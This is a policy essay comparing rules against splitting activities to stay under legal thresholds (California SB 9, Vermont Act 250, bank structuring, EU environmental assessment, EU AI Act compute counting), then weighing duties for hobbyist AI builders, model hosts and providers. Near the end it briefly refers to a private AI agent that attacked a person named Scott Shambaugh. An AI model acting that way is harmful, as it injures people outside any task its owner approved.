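| A stricter category | Leaving the provider's duties to a customer or supplier | Observed under EU data protection law, conjecture under the Act |

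Hardly any of these tactics reduce the regulated activity. If a company relabels its tutoring software as a general-purpose assistant, the same pupils still use it for the same homework. Yew and colleagues compare this with seed producers who began altering seeds with radiation and chemicals after the EU regulated genetically modified crops. The new seeds had similar qualities but fell outside the legal definition.

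Some of these methods seem unlikely to work. The court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case against Google because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an internet address in the state. According to its preamble, the AI Act covers companies that run a system abroad if they intend its output to be used in the EU. If the Commission keeps to its draft guidelines, having a person approve each result won't help a system qualify for the exemption from the high-risk rules either.

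The evidence for the open-source method is better, but it doesn't show that the AI Act caused the behaviour. Companies were already releasing models under restrictive licences, or without documentation, before the Act existed. They may do so to attract engineers or weaken a competitor, as Yew and colleagues point out, and would probably continue if the exemption disappeared. Showing that the Act was the cause would require a before-and-after comparison like the one in New York, where 99-flat buildings were rare before the tax break and common after it. Nobody has yet published one for the Act.

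Yew and colleagues also include only lawful conduct in their taxonomy, which suits their purpose. But in France the most common response to the threshold seems to have been to report a false number. The taxonomy would leave that out, so it can't be used to predict total avoidance.

Under a compute threshold, the closest equivalent to shrinking is to train a small model to imitate a large one. The developer may report much less computing than the large model needed, yet keep most of its ability. Engineers do this routinely because small models are cheaper to run, so a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is not by itself evidence of avoidance. A developer could also try splitting the training across sites. A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that a well-funded developer could train models above the legal thresholds on many separate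 sites, each too small to need registration under the strictest current proposals.

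## Whether rules against splitting work

A developer who trains one model across many small sites, or puts up three 99-flat buildings on one plot, stays under a size threshold only if the law looks at each part alone. An aggregation rule prevents this by counting parts together, but its drafters have to decide which parts to count. They have variously chosen parts that one person controls, parts close together in place and time, parts that somebody divided on purpose, parts of a single project, and everything that went into a single product.

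### How many splits a rule has to catch

The 1,600-unit firm in the earlier example could spend £1,200 a year on three extra companies to avoid a compliance cost of £2,000. Suppose officials detect such arrangements with probability *d*, then charge the firm what it should have paid plus a fine *F*. If *k* is the cost of splitting and *C* the compliance cost, splitting pays only if:

*k* < *C* − *d* × (*C* + *F*)

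With no fine, officials have to detect 40% of splits to make splitting pointless for this firm. If the extra companies cost only £20 each, so that splitting costs £60, they have to detect 97%. Adding a fine of £8,000 lowers that to about 19%. When splitting is cheap, a rule needs very good detection or heavy penalties. Heavy penalties are dangerous when the test for splitting is vague, because honest people will sometimes fail it.

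### Common control: California's lot splits

Since 2022, California's SB 9 has required cities to approve the division of a single-family lot into two without a planner's judgement. If a city doesn't answer within 60 days, the split is approved by default. In a companion section, the California Legislature (2025) gives similar automatic approval to two homes on a lot, so one original lot can end up with four homes. Without further limits, an owner could split the halves again, or buy a row of lots and split each one, and build a housing estate that no planner had reviewed.

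The text on the legal database Counsel Stack prohibits splitting a lot that came from an SB 9 split. It also prohibits anyone from splitting a lot under SB 9 if they, or "any person acting in concert with" them, have already split an adjacent one under SB 9.

The first bar applies to the land, so a clerk can check it against the parcel map in minutes. The second depends on a relationship between people, which no map shows, and the section doesn't define "acting in concert". A brother or a company with the same director might well count. One city's ordinance, in Code Publishing's *Urban Lot Splits*, addresses this by making the owner sign an affidavit that nobody acting in concert has split the lot next door, which leaves the city relying on the applicant's word.

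The second bar also covers only adjacent lots, so by itself it would let someone who owned ten in a row split every other one. That is difficult in practice because applicants must also swear that they intend to live in one of the homes as their principal residence for at least three years, and nobody can honestly swear that for five lots at once. Certain non-profit housing bodies are exempt from the oath. But the oath is about intention, so an owner whose plans change a year later may still have sworn truthfully.

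The rules also restrict honest owners. Someone who wants to split a lot and rent out both halves can't, even if they own nothing else in the state. Cities have to report how many applications they receive each year, but those totals don't show how many owners the rules turned away, or how many got around them by first selling the lot next door to a friend. No published study seems to have tried to measure either number.

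### Place and time: Vermont's ten homes

Vermont's land use law, Act 250, requires a state permit for larger developments. The general threshold for housing is ten homes. The definitions in the Vermont General Assembly's *10 V.S.A. § 6001*, as amended through 2025, count every home a person builds within five miles and within any continuous five years. A builder who puts up six homes in 2024 and four more three miles away in 2027 has therefore reached the threshold. The two groups would not be counted together if the second were six miles away or built in 2030.

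These limits are easy to apply and easy to plan around. A patient builder can put up nine homes every five years indefinitely. The harder question is who counts as one person. Vermont's answer puts the burden of proof on different people depending on the relationship:

- Affiliated individuals and companies count as one person if they share in the profit from dividing the land.
- Parents, children and spouses count together unless the person shows that they will gain nothing from the relative's division of land.
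- Small shareholders, lawyers, estate agents and lenders don't count as affiliated merely because of those roles, unless there is substantial evidence that they meant to evade the law.

This wording is more careful than "acting in concert". It puts the burden of proof on families, who are the most likely to split a holding informally and the best placed to explain themselves. But a daughter who builds three houses may have to prove that her father, who built seven across the valley, does not benefit from them. Two unconnected builders can also each put nine homes on neighbouring fields, so the village gets 18 homes without state review.

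The legislature has also weakened the count to get more homes built. Homes in priority housing projects, a class of mixed-income housing, count only within their own project. A builder can therefore put up one of these projects in a town centre and nine ordinary homes a mile away without reaching ten. The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 152* (2026) extended a temporary exemption for some projects of up to 50 homes until January 2028. Lawmakers also repealed a rule that would have added up the lengths of a landowner's new roads and driveways. It was due to start in July 2026 but was repealed that spring, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *LBH* (2026), an account by a housing campaign that wanted it gone.

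Developers sometimes want their land counted together. In *Windham Windsor Housing Trust JO Appeal* (Justia), opponents of an affordable housing scheme in Putney argued that it did not qualify for the priority housing exemption because a road between its lots made them non-contiguous. A rule that counts parts together for one purpose gives people a reason to argue over whether they should be counted together for another.

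### Purpose: the crime of splitting deposits

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A bank adds up the cash deposits it knows a customer made on the same day, but that misses someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, or uses two banks. Splitting transactions to evade the report, which lawyers call structuring, has been a crime since 1986. This rule doesn't need to set a time period or distance, because it covers any number of deposits that someone split for that purpose.

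The difficulty is proving intent, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno, Nevada, $160,000 from playing blackjack, and returned with $100,000 in cash. The staff told him they would have to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. They lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went round the local banks, buying a cheque for less than $10,000 at each.

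A jury convicted Ratzlaf after the judge told them that the government had to prove he knew about the reporting duty and meant to avoid it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only those who broke it "willfully", which the majority read as requiring proof that he knew his conduct was unlawful. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that people have innocent reasons to keep deposits small, such as fear of burglars or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

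Congress changed the law within the year. Prosecutors now have to prove that a person knew of the reporting duty and acted to evade it, but not that the person knew this was a crime. The law applies even if the money came from a legal source.

The burden fell heavily on small cash businesses, whose ordinary deposits can look like structuring. In 2014 the New York Times reported that the tax authorities had seized about $33,000 from the account of Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, without charging her with a crime. She said her mother had taught her to keep deposits under $10,000 to save the bank paperwork. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed a sample of structuring cases involving seizures and found that about nine in ten concerned legally earned money. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money from an illegal source or money structured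 to hide another crime.

Banks still report very large numbers of suspected structuring cases, so making structuring an offence has not ended the practice. Nobody has measured how much more common it would be if it were legal.

### One project: environmental assessment in Europe

EU law requires an environmental assessment before a government approves a project likely to have significant effects on the environment. For many kinds of project, member states may set thresholds below which developers normally don't need an assessment. Ireland set its thresholds at 70 hectares for new forests and 50 hectares for peat extraction, and the European Commission took it to court.

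Ireland's aggregation rule for forestry added up what one developer planted over three years. In 1999, the Court of Justice found the rule inadequate in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), because different developers, encouraged by grants, could plant next to each other, each keeping under 70 hectares, and nobody would assess the resulting forest. This is the same gap as Vermont's neighbouring fields. The record on peat was worse, as no peat project had ever been assessed, although small-scale mechanised digging was steadily destroying bogs that mattered for conservation.

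The Court found two faults in thresholds based on size alone. They left out location, though even a small project can do serious damage on highly sensitive land. They also left out cumulative effect, so every project of a certain kind could escape assessment even if together the projects did significant harm. A member state that sets thresholds must therefore ensure that developers can't get around the law by splitting projects. The Commission did not have to show that any forester had meant to evade assessment.

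Ireland lowered its thresholds to 50 hectares for forestry and 30 for peat, and let authorities require assessments of smaller projects. In 2008 the Court ruled against Ireland again, because its thresholds for some farming and fish farming projects were based only on size. A court can order a government to count cumulative harm, but the government still has to write the rule, which took Ireland many years.

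English courts have had to decide what counts as one project in the first place. In *Wingfield v Canterbury City Council* (2019), about planned housing near Canterbury, Mrs Justice Lang drew four factors from earlier cases. Suppose a builder applies for 140 homes on each of two adjoining fields, when the usual threshold for considering an assessment is more than 150 homes or five hectares:

| Factor | Suggests one project | Suggests two |
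|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The same company promotes both fields | Two unconnected companies do |
| Timing of decisions | The same committee decides both on one day, with reports that refer to each other | The applications are years apart |
| Functional dependence | The second field's only access road crosses the first | Each has its own road and drains |
| Independent justification | Neither scheme would go ahead alone | The builder would pursue either without the other |

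No single factor settles the matter, so a builder can't avoid the rule by changing just one of them. If the second field is put in another company's name, the two fields still share a road. But the outcome is uncertain, because the council has to weigh the factors and may get it wrong. In 2023 the Court of Appeal quashed permission for a railway bridge near Tewkesbury because the council had considered it separately from the 826 homes it was meant to serve, though the bridge had no use without them. The mistake was corrected only because a parish council was willing to go to court, and objectors have just six weeks to start a case.

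Small builders bear little of this burden, because the law lists only certain kinds of project and house extensions aren't among them. It is unclear whether the project test has reduced splitting. Developers and councils have lost in court, but nobody seems to have counted schemes just below a threshold before and after a judgment.

### Accumulated input: counting compute in the EU

With compute thresholds, a regulator can add up everything that went into one model without asking who controls the parts or why they are separate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, from the main training run through any added after release. A provider that trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, releases it, and then adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>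 can't call the result a new model, so the total crosses the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold for systemic risk. Spreading one training run over many sites doesn't lower the total either.

The difficulty is deciding what contributed:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The provider's own training and later fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain |
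| Training other models whose weights the provider merges in or starts from | Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate |
| | Research whose only use is what engineers learn from it |

Some of these exclusions are practical. Published synthetic data may look like any other text on the internet, and nobody could trace the compute behind it. The exclusion for imitation, which engineers call distillation, is much more generous. If a company trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and distils it into a smaller one, the smaller model's total leaves out the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

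A provider may also choose its own estimation method as long as, in its best judgement, the result is within 30% of the true figure. A reported 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> is therefore acceptable even if the true figure turns out to be 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of a significant change. The new provider's documents need to cover only the modification, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the duties for systemic risk. A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for others.

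A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened", and the one-third rule achieves that. The Commission itself expected few modifications to reach the line at first. But the rule is relative, and this produces odd results at both ends:

- If one firm trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and an unconnected firm adds 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the total is above the threshold for systemic risk. The addition is only 28% of the original, so the second firm is probably not a provider, and the first answers only for its own part.
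- If the original used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, another firm can spend 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on modifying it and stay under a third. That is three times the compute that would create a presumption of systemic risk in a new model.
- If the original developer keeps its figure secret and nobody can estimate it, the line for modifying that same model drops to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

The guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of successive unconnected modifiers. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, and it treats the one-third figure as an indication, so it could still act in a flagrant case. The guidelines don't bind the EU's courts.

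### Drafting against the gaps in the count

The most detailed proposals for repairing compute thresholds come from Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines appeared and while President Biden's executive order was still in force, so the Commission has since settled some of their questions. They describe four techniques that give a developer more capability for less training compute:

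| Technique | EU position since July 2025 | Their proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | Counted if the provider does it; one-third rule for others | Count fine-tuning in the United States once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse, including distillation | Larger model's training not counted | Cover the smaller model whenever the larger one is above the line, or make the line ten times lower |
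| Expansion, which adds new parts to a trained model | Compute behind the starting model counted | Lower the line to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or cautiously to 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| More computing for each answer | Not counted | Convert the excess into equivalent training compute and add it |

Whether a rule left a gap on fine-tuning depended on a few words. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble names fine-tuning. The executive order referred only to a model that "was trained using" a certain amount of compute. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over the threshold, so a developer could have trained a model to just below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and then fine-tuned it without that compute counting. Its successor, SB 53, counts compute used for later changes to a model.

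Pistillo and Villalobos did not want the United States simply to copy the word "cumulative", because ordinary fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as the original training and is far too common to track. They derived their 15% figure from published data on how a language model's error falls as compute grows. They estimate that the error varies by about 1% by chance, so a 2% improvement is probably real. Error is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement takes 0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup> times the compute, an increase of 14.4%.

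A cutoff of this kind creates a new notch. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, fine-tune it with 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just under 15% of that, and escape a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that the total exceeds. The proposal also suggests that its rule would make American models of 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP subject to the threshold, but adding 15% brings such a model to only about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission's approach to a provider's own fine-tuning is simpler and leaves no such gap. Its one-third rule for outsiders is looser than a 15% cutoff, and the Commission gives no comparable calculation for it.

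Their distillation proposal addresses the most serious remaining gap, which is widest where the developer never sells the larger model. But covering every smaller model with a large teacher would take in many small parties. They note that six people made Orca, a model that learned from OpenAI's. A tenfold lower threshold is just as blunt, since their chart of distilled models shows a saving of only 60%, or a factor of 2.5. A narrower clause would count the teacher's compute only where the same company, or one it controls, trained both models. This would borrow the common control test from property law. That test works least well against strangers, but here the parties are usually one firm with one set of accounts.

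Setting a separate threshold for each technique invites arguments about which technique a developer used. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76% from expansion, and a developer who combined expansion with two other methods would have an incentive to call it something else.

The proposal on computing for each answer has a deeper problem, because the customer often decides how long a model works on a question. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training. If one customer runs a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model a thousand times on each problem, it is hard to say whether or when the provider has crossed a threshold. A law could require tests at high settings before release, which would measure the capability directly, without converting computing per answer into an equivalent amount of training.

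### Proof, cost and evidence

The five kinds of rule differ most in what an official has to show:

| Rule | What officials have to show | Cost to honest small parties | Evidence that it reduced splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common control (SB 9) | That neighbours acted together | An affidavit, and living on the site | None found |
| Place and time (Act 250) | Distances, dates and affiliation | A running count of homes, including relatives' | Indirect at best |
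| Purpose (deposits) | Knowledge of the report and intent to evade it | Low for most, severe for some cash businesses | None found |
| One project (environmental assessment) | Links between schemes | Small for minor works, legal uncertainty near the line | Court rulings, no counts |
| Accumulated input (EU compute) | Training records | Almost nothing for ordinary fine-tuning | Too early |

Limited evidence suggests that Vermont's rule against splitting constrains builders. VLCT, which represents the state's towns and cities, reports that temporary exemptions from Act 250 led to several new housing developments. The exemptions would have made less difference if builders could easily have avoided review by splitting their projects. However, the towns welcomed the exemptions, and some of those homes might have been built anyway.

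The EU rules are too new to judge. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers over AI models began only on 2 August 2026. A useful test, modelled on the count of 99-flat buildings in New York, would be to look for an unusual number of models just under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Officials could make this count because providers of general-purpose models must record their training compute in documents that the Commission can request. The count would miss many freely released models, because the Act exempts their providers from keeping those documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

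## What this means for hobbyist and small-scale AI

Hobbyists fall far below the compute thresholds for new models, so their duties depend on other parts of the law. In the EU, the main ones are the AI Act's exclusions for personal use, research and open-source software, all of which are narrower than they sound.

### Personal use, research and open source in the EU

The personal-use exclusion exempts "deployers who are natural persons" from the Act's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* (text as amended in July 2026). For example, a woman who uses an AI system at home to plan her marathon training has no duties under the Act.

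Even tiny unpaid organisations don't qualify. Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an organisation is the deployer when its staff use a system on its behalf. The same reasoning probably makes the football club the deployer of its chatbot, and a club is not a natural person.

The exclusion also doesn't cover providers. If the runner builds her own training planner and puts it online for strangers, she may become a provider even if she charges nothing. Her best defence is that the supply isn't commercial. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, occasional supply by hobbyists normally doesn't count as commercial, so one upload is probably safe, but fifty a month with a donation link might not be.

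A person can also become a provider by putting a system into service, which the Act defines without mentioning commercial activity. The definition covers supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use and building one for your own use. Read literally, it makes a man who builds a tool at home to undress photographs of his colleagues a provider, and the ban on such tools covers him even if he never shares it. But a provider must also act under its own name or trademark, which hardly fits a private tool, so the point is unsettled. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, part of the Act's preamble, shows that lawmakers knew private use can affect other people. They mostly left such harm to criminal and civil law.

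The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. The second is more useful to hobbyists, because experimenting on a home computer is development. The Commission gives the example of a developer who tests manipulative techniques that the Act might forbid in a consumer product. The protection ends at release, and labelling a download "for research only" probably doesn't help if anyone can use it for anything.

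The open-source exclusion frees almost nobody from any duty. It covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules, and nearly all the Act's duties for systems apply to those three groups. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that most AI systems have no extra duties anyway. An open-source chatbot must still tell people they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and an open-source image generator must still mark its pictures as artificial. The four-month grace period that the European Parliament and Council gave older generators ended on 2 December 2026.

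Two other open-source exemptions matter more:

- Providers of general-purpose models can skip some documentation if they release the model under an open licence and meet transparency conditions, as EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* explains. They must still publish a summary of the training data. The Commission doesn't accept a licence that forbids commercial use as open, although hobbyists often choose one.
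- People who publish free tools or components, other than general-purpose models, don't have to sign agreements with companies that build them into high-risk systems. Without this exemption, a hobbyist whose free code ended up in a hospital's triage software would have to agree in writing what information and help to give the hospital's supplier.

### Colorado's simpler line

Under Colorado's 2026 law, a developer or deployer is "a person doing business in Colorado", so the law doesn't cover most hobbyists, whatever they publish. It also doesn't cover people who develop and use a tool solely for research, if the tool plays no part in a real decision, or people whose component ends up in a covered tool without their actual knowledge.

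Suppose a retired programmer posts a free tool that scores CVs. In Colorado she probably has no legal duties, but an employer that uses her tool has to explain its rejections, even without documentation from her. In the EU, CV scoring will be a high-risk use from December 2027, so the open-source exclusion won't protect her. Her duties will depend on whether her upload counts as putting the system into service, or as more than a hobby. If they apply, she will have to run a quality management system, though she would probably take the tool down instead.

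Colorado's approach is better for this case because the employer chose the tool, made the decision, and can stop using a tool it can't explain. The approach works badly for harm unrelated to a business decision, such as sexual deepfakes, which the Colorado law doesn't cover.

### Five cases under the four approaches

The comparison uses a hypothetical version of each of the four approaches. The size rule exempts anyone with fewer than 50 staff who uses less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for training. The activity rule exempts a system that reaches fewer than 1,000 people a year and doesn't send anything or spend money without its user's approval. Under the third rule, an official decides whether the effect on other people is trivial. The fourth exempts nobody, but lets small parties file a short notice instead of meeting the full duties. The figures in the cases are invented, except for 430 downloads,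 which is the average that Hawkins and his colleagues found for models of real people.

| Case | Size | Limits on the activity | Judging each use | Lighter duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football club's chatbot with 200 users | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | One notice |
| Image model tuned at home on photographs of a real singer, downloaded 430 times | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | One notice |
| Five-person firm that screens 3,000 would-be tenants a year for 200 landlords | Exempt | Covered | Covered | One notice |
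| Homework chatbot divided among 40 affiliates, each with 5 staff and 900 users | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on whether the official looks at one affiliate or all | 40 notices |
| Private agent with access to its owner's email and bank card | Exempt | Covered if it acts without approval | Depends on how the owner runs it | One notice |

The size rule exempts all five, so it can't separate the football club from the firm that screens tenants.

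For the club, the only disagreement is over the notice, which would probably cost more than the harm it could prevent among 200 users. EU law already requires a line on the page telling visitors they are talking to a machine, which is cheaper and more useful.

The image model passes both numerical tests, although it can do great harm even if few people download it. An official judging its use would see the danger at once, but only after somebody had found the file. A notice wouldn't help the singer much either, since she would have to know the register existed and search it.

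In the tenant-screening case, the exemption depends on whether the law counts applicants per landlord or per screening firm. Each landlord sees about 15 applicants a year, so a per-landlord limit would exempt all 200 of them, but the five-person firm that screens for them handles 3,000. Counting at the firm makes more sense because one mistake can affect an applicant repeatedly. If its software confuses an applicant with a debtor of the same name, every landlord who uses it may turn that person away, whereas with one careless landlord they would lose only one flat. If the software wrongly flags 2% of applicants, that is 60 people a year.

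EU law may cover only part of this case. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, and its preamble gives access to housing as one of the reasons, but the list doesn't mention private tenancies. A tool that scores an applicant's ability to pay rent is probably high-risk, while one that ranks applicants by their references may not be. With fewer than ten staff, the firm could use simplified paperwork, according to a guide for small firms on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but its size wouldn't exempt it. Colorado's law lists home rentals explicitly. If a landlord there used the firm's tool to discriminate illegally, a court would divide the fault between them. The firm would be liable only for uses it had intended or advertised, and neither side could use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

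The 40 affiliates together have 200 staff and 36,000 users, but each one is below both numerical limits. Setting up 39 extra companies to avoid a £2,000 compliance cost would make no financial sense, because at £400 each they would cost £15,600 a year. The danger is greater where the companies already exist, as in a franchise, or where extra online accounts are enough, since 39 accounts at £20 each would cost £780. In these cases the notices are useful even if nobody reads them closely, because 40 entries with the same software and owner stand out in a register.

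Neither staff numbers nor a notice shows whether a private agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh will do harm. Limiting what the agent may do without its owner's approval addresses the risk more directly, just as the limit on eaves near a boundary is based on what the neighbour sees. But owners may click "approve" without reading, so this condition reduces the risk less than it appears to.

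*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and that much of the risk comes from choices people make when deploying them. The personal-use exclusion exempts people who make those choices at home from all duties under the Act.

### A candidate rule

No single approach handles all five cases well, but a rule could combine parts of each:

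1. An AI system that reaches fewer than 1,000 people a year is exempt.
2. Above 1,000 people, the operator files a short notice. Above 20,000, the full duties apply.
3. Listed dangerous uses don't qualify for the exemption at any size. The list could include sexual images and cloned voices of real people, decisions about jobs, homes, credit or medical care, and agents that send or spend without approval. Each has its own duties, such as a ban for the first and a spending cap and contact address for the last.
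4. Systems that one person or group controls count together.
5. The regulator reviews the figures and the list every three years.

The two levels follow from the break-even formula. If a notice costs £20 and removes 2p of harm per user, it is worthwhile above 1,000 users. If the full duties cost a further £2,000 and remove a further 10p of harm per user, they are worthwhile above 20,000 users. A regulator would need to replace these amounts with real estimates.

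Under this rule, the football club has no duties. The tuned image model is illegal if it is meant for making sexual images of the singer without her consent. The tenant-screening firm has to explain its decisions despite its small size. The affiliates together have 36,000 users, so they have the full duties. The private agent needs a spending cap and a contact address unless its owner approves each message and payment. With a contact address, Shambaugh would have known whom to complain to.

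If the rules exempt systems that reach few people, harms too small to notice can still add up. A million systems could each annoy 900 strangers without any operator having any duty to them. The exemption therefore shouldn't remove duties that take almost no effort, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Where the nuisance falls on one place, such as a software project or a newspaper's letters page, the people who run it can set conditions for everybody, as Matplotlib did for code contributions. Reach is also hard to count for a model that people download and run at home, so the rule has to rely mainly on the list in that case.

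Lists of dangerous uses lag behind events. Nudification apps had been spreading for years before the EU's ban took effect, as Koever (2026) recounts in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an article for the German site netzpolitik.org. Letting a regulator add uses within months would shorten this delay but not eliminate it, and the first victims would have only ordinary criminal and civil law to rely on. A list also covers harmless cases, such as a man who clones his own voice to read to his grandchildren. Fitting the duty to the danger would address this. For cloned voices, the rule could require the speaker's consent, which he already has.

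It would be unfair to add up every club that uses the same commercial chatbot, because a volunteer can't know how many others use it. Counting systems together only when the same operator controls them avoids this, since 40 independent clubs share only a supplier. A franchise's systems would still be counted together if the company that sets up and supplies the chatbot counts as the operator. It is harder to detect operators who split one system across many accounts. If 39 extra accounts cost £780 and the full duties cost £2,000, officials would have to catch 61% of offenders to make splitting pointless. A fine of £8,000 on top of the unpaid cost would bring that down to about 12%. A fine of that size is safer with a clear test of control than with a test of intent.

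**Requiring a notice.** The people who file notices are the ones least likely to cause trouble. Hobbyists may never hear of the duty, and New York's hiring law suggests that many others won't bother. But the notice is mainly meant to warn operators and show clustering, and it can do both even if only some people file. The company selling access to the model could also remind customers when their usage nears the level that requires a notice, or file for them with their agreement. The public part of the register should leave out private individuals' names and addresses.

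There is still a notch at 20,000 users, where an operator's costs jump by £2,000. If each user brings in £2 of profit, operators who would otherwise reach between 20,000 and 21,000 users have an incentive to stop at 20,000. This range is narrow because £2,000 is small compared with the profit of a service that size.

Scheduled reviews give lobbyists a regular chance to seek changes to an exemption, and legislators may raise a limit far beyond inflation, as Congress did with the parcel exemption. If the exemption expired unless legislators voted to renew it, they could not neglect it, but volunteers would lose it whenever the legislature was late. A milder rule would keep the limits in force but require the regulator to publish certain facts before each review, including the number of systems just below each limit, the complaints about exempt systems, and what a model on a home computer can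 now do. Legislators could still ignore these facts, but the public would be able to see that they had.

### Duties for hosts and model providers

Hobbyists can't meet some duties that are easy for the companies they depend on. Those companies are the hosts, whose websites store models for download, and the providers of the large models that hobbyists adapt or pay to use.

The main argument for giving duties to the websites that host models is that there are so few of them. Hawkins and his colleagues found nearly 35,000 models of real people by searching two websites, and the sites' owners could run the same search. Officials would struggle to deal with each maker separately. In Germany the job falls to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which according to Koever received more than 40 new posts for its work on the Act. If 40 officials did nothing else, each would have about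 875 of those models to deal with.

Meyers and his colleagues argue that the Act barely takes account of hosts, although hosts could be pivotal in spotting risks and passing on information. They also point out that if a general-purpose model doesn't pose systemic risk, its provider has no duty under the Act to monitor it after release or to tell customers about serious incidents. A company that learned its model was giving out home addresses would not have to warn the football club. The researchers want everyone in the chain to share the information that others need to deal with an incident. Amazon and Microsoft, which both offer other companies' models through their cloud services, supported the research. That funding is only a mild reason for doubt, because the proposal would add to such companies' duties as well as other people's.

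The Commission already uses a similar principle. Under its guidelines on prohibited practices, each party's duties should be interpreted proportionately, taking into account who is best placed to prevent the harm. This helps divide responsibility between providers and deployers, but a host is often neither.

The case against is strongest on liability. The AI Act leaves hosts' liability to the Digital Services Act, under which a host generally isn't liable for illegal material until it knows about it. If hosts were liable for every file from the start, they would delete anything doubtful, including lawful art and research. A host also can't tell from a model file whether the person it depicts consented. Koever reports a related warning from AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that monitors automated systems, that making open-source developers liable for every misuse by strangers would paralyse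 free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it.

Koever replies that the new rules address this, because people who deliberately remove an open model's safeguards are responsible for their own version. The legal text is less clear, because a provider's duty to have safeguards depends on what counts as "significant technical modification". Training an add-on takes little effort but lets the model depict a person it couldn't depict before. If the Commission's final guidelines treat this as insignificant, the developer of the original model may have to guard against it, which nobody can do reliably once strangers have a copy. If they treat it as significant, responsibility falls on thousands of anonymous hobbyists.

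Pressure on hosts can also lead people who can't post a file on a large site to move to one that ignores complaints. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that outsiders can't verify the safeguards of the big nudification sites that stayed online when the ban began. Pressure on model providers also reduces customers' privacy, since a company that looks for misuse has to examine what its customers type. Hobbyists who run a model on their own machines avoid that monitoring.

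These objections are strong against making hosts and providers liable for whatever their users do, but much weaker against narrow duties to act quickly on reports, search new uploads for the listed uses, and pass warnings on to customers. A large host already has the files, tags and upload form. Some uploads would move to worse sites, but those sites are harder to find, and most of the downloads that Hawkins and his colleagues counted probably depended on easy search.

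If a de minimis exemption freed small hosts from all duties, the worst files would move to them. Sites of any size should therefore have to act on reports. The work grows with the number of reports, and a site that receives none has nothing to do. Automatic searching is expensive to set up however few files a site has, so it makes sense only for large sites. A volunteer who runs a forum with 50 files can look through them by hand.
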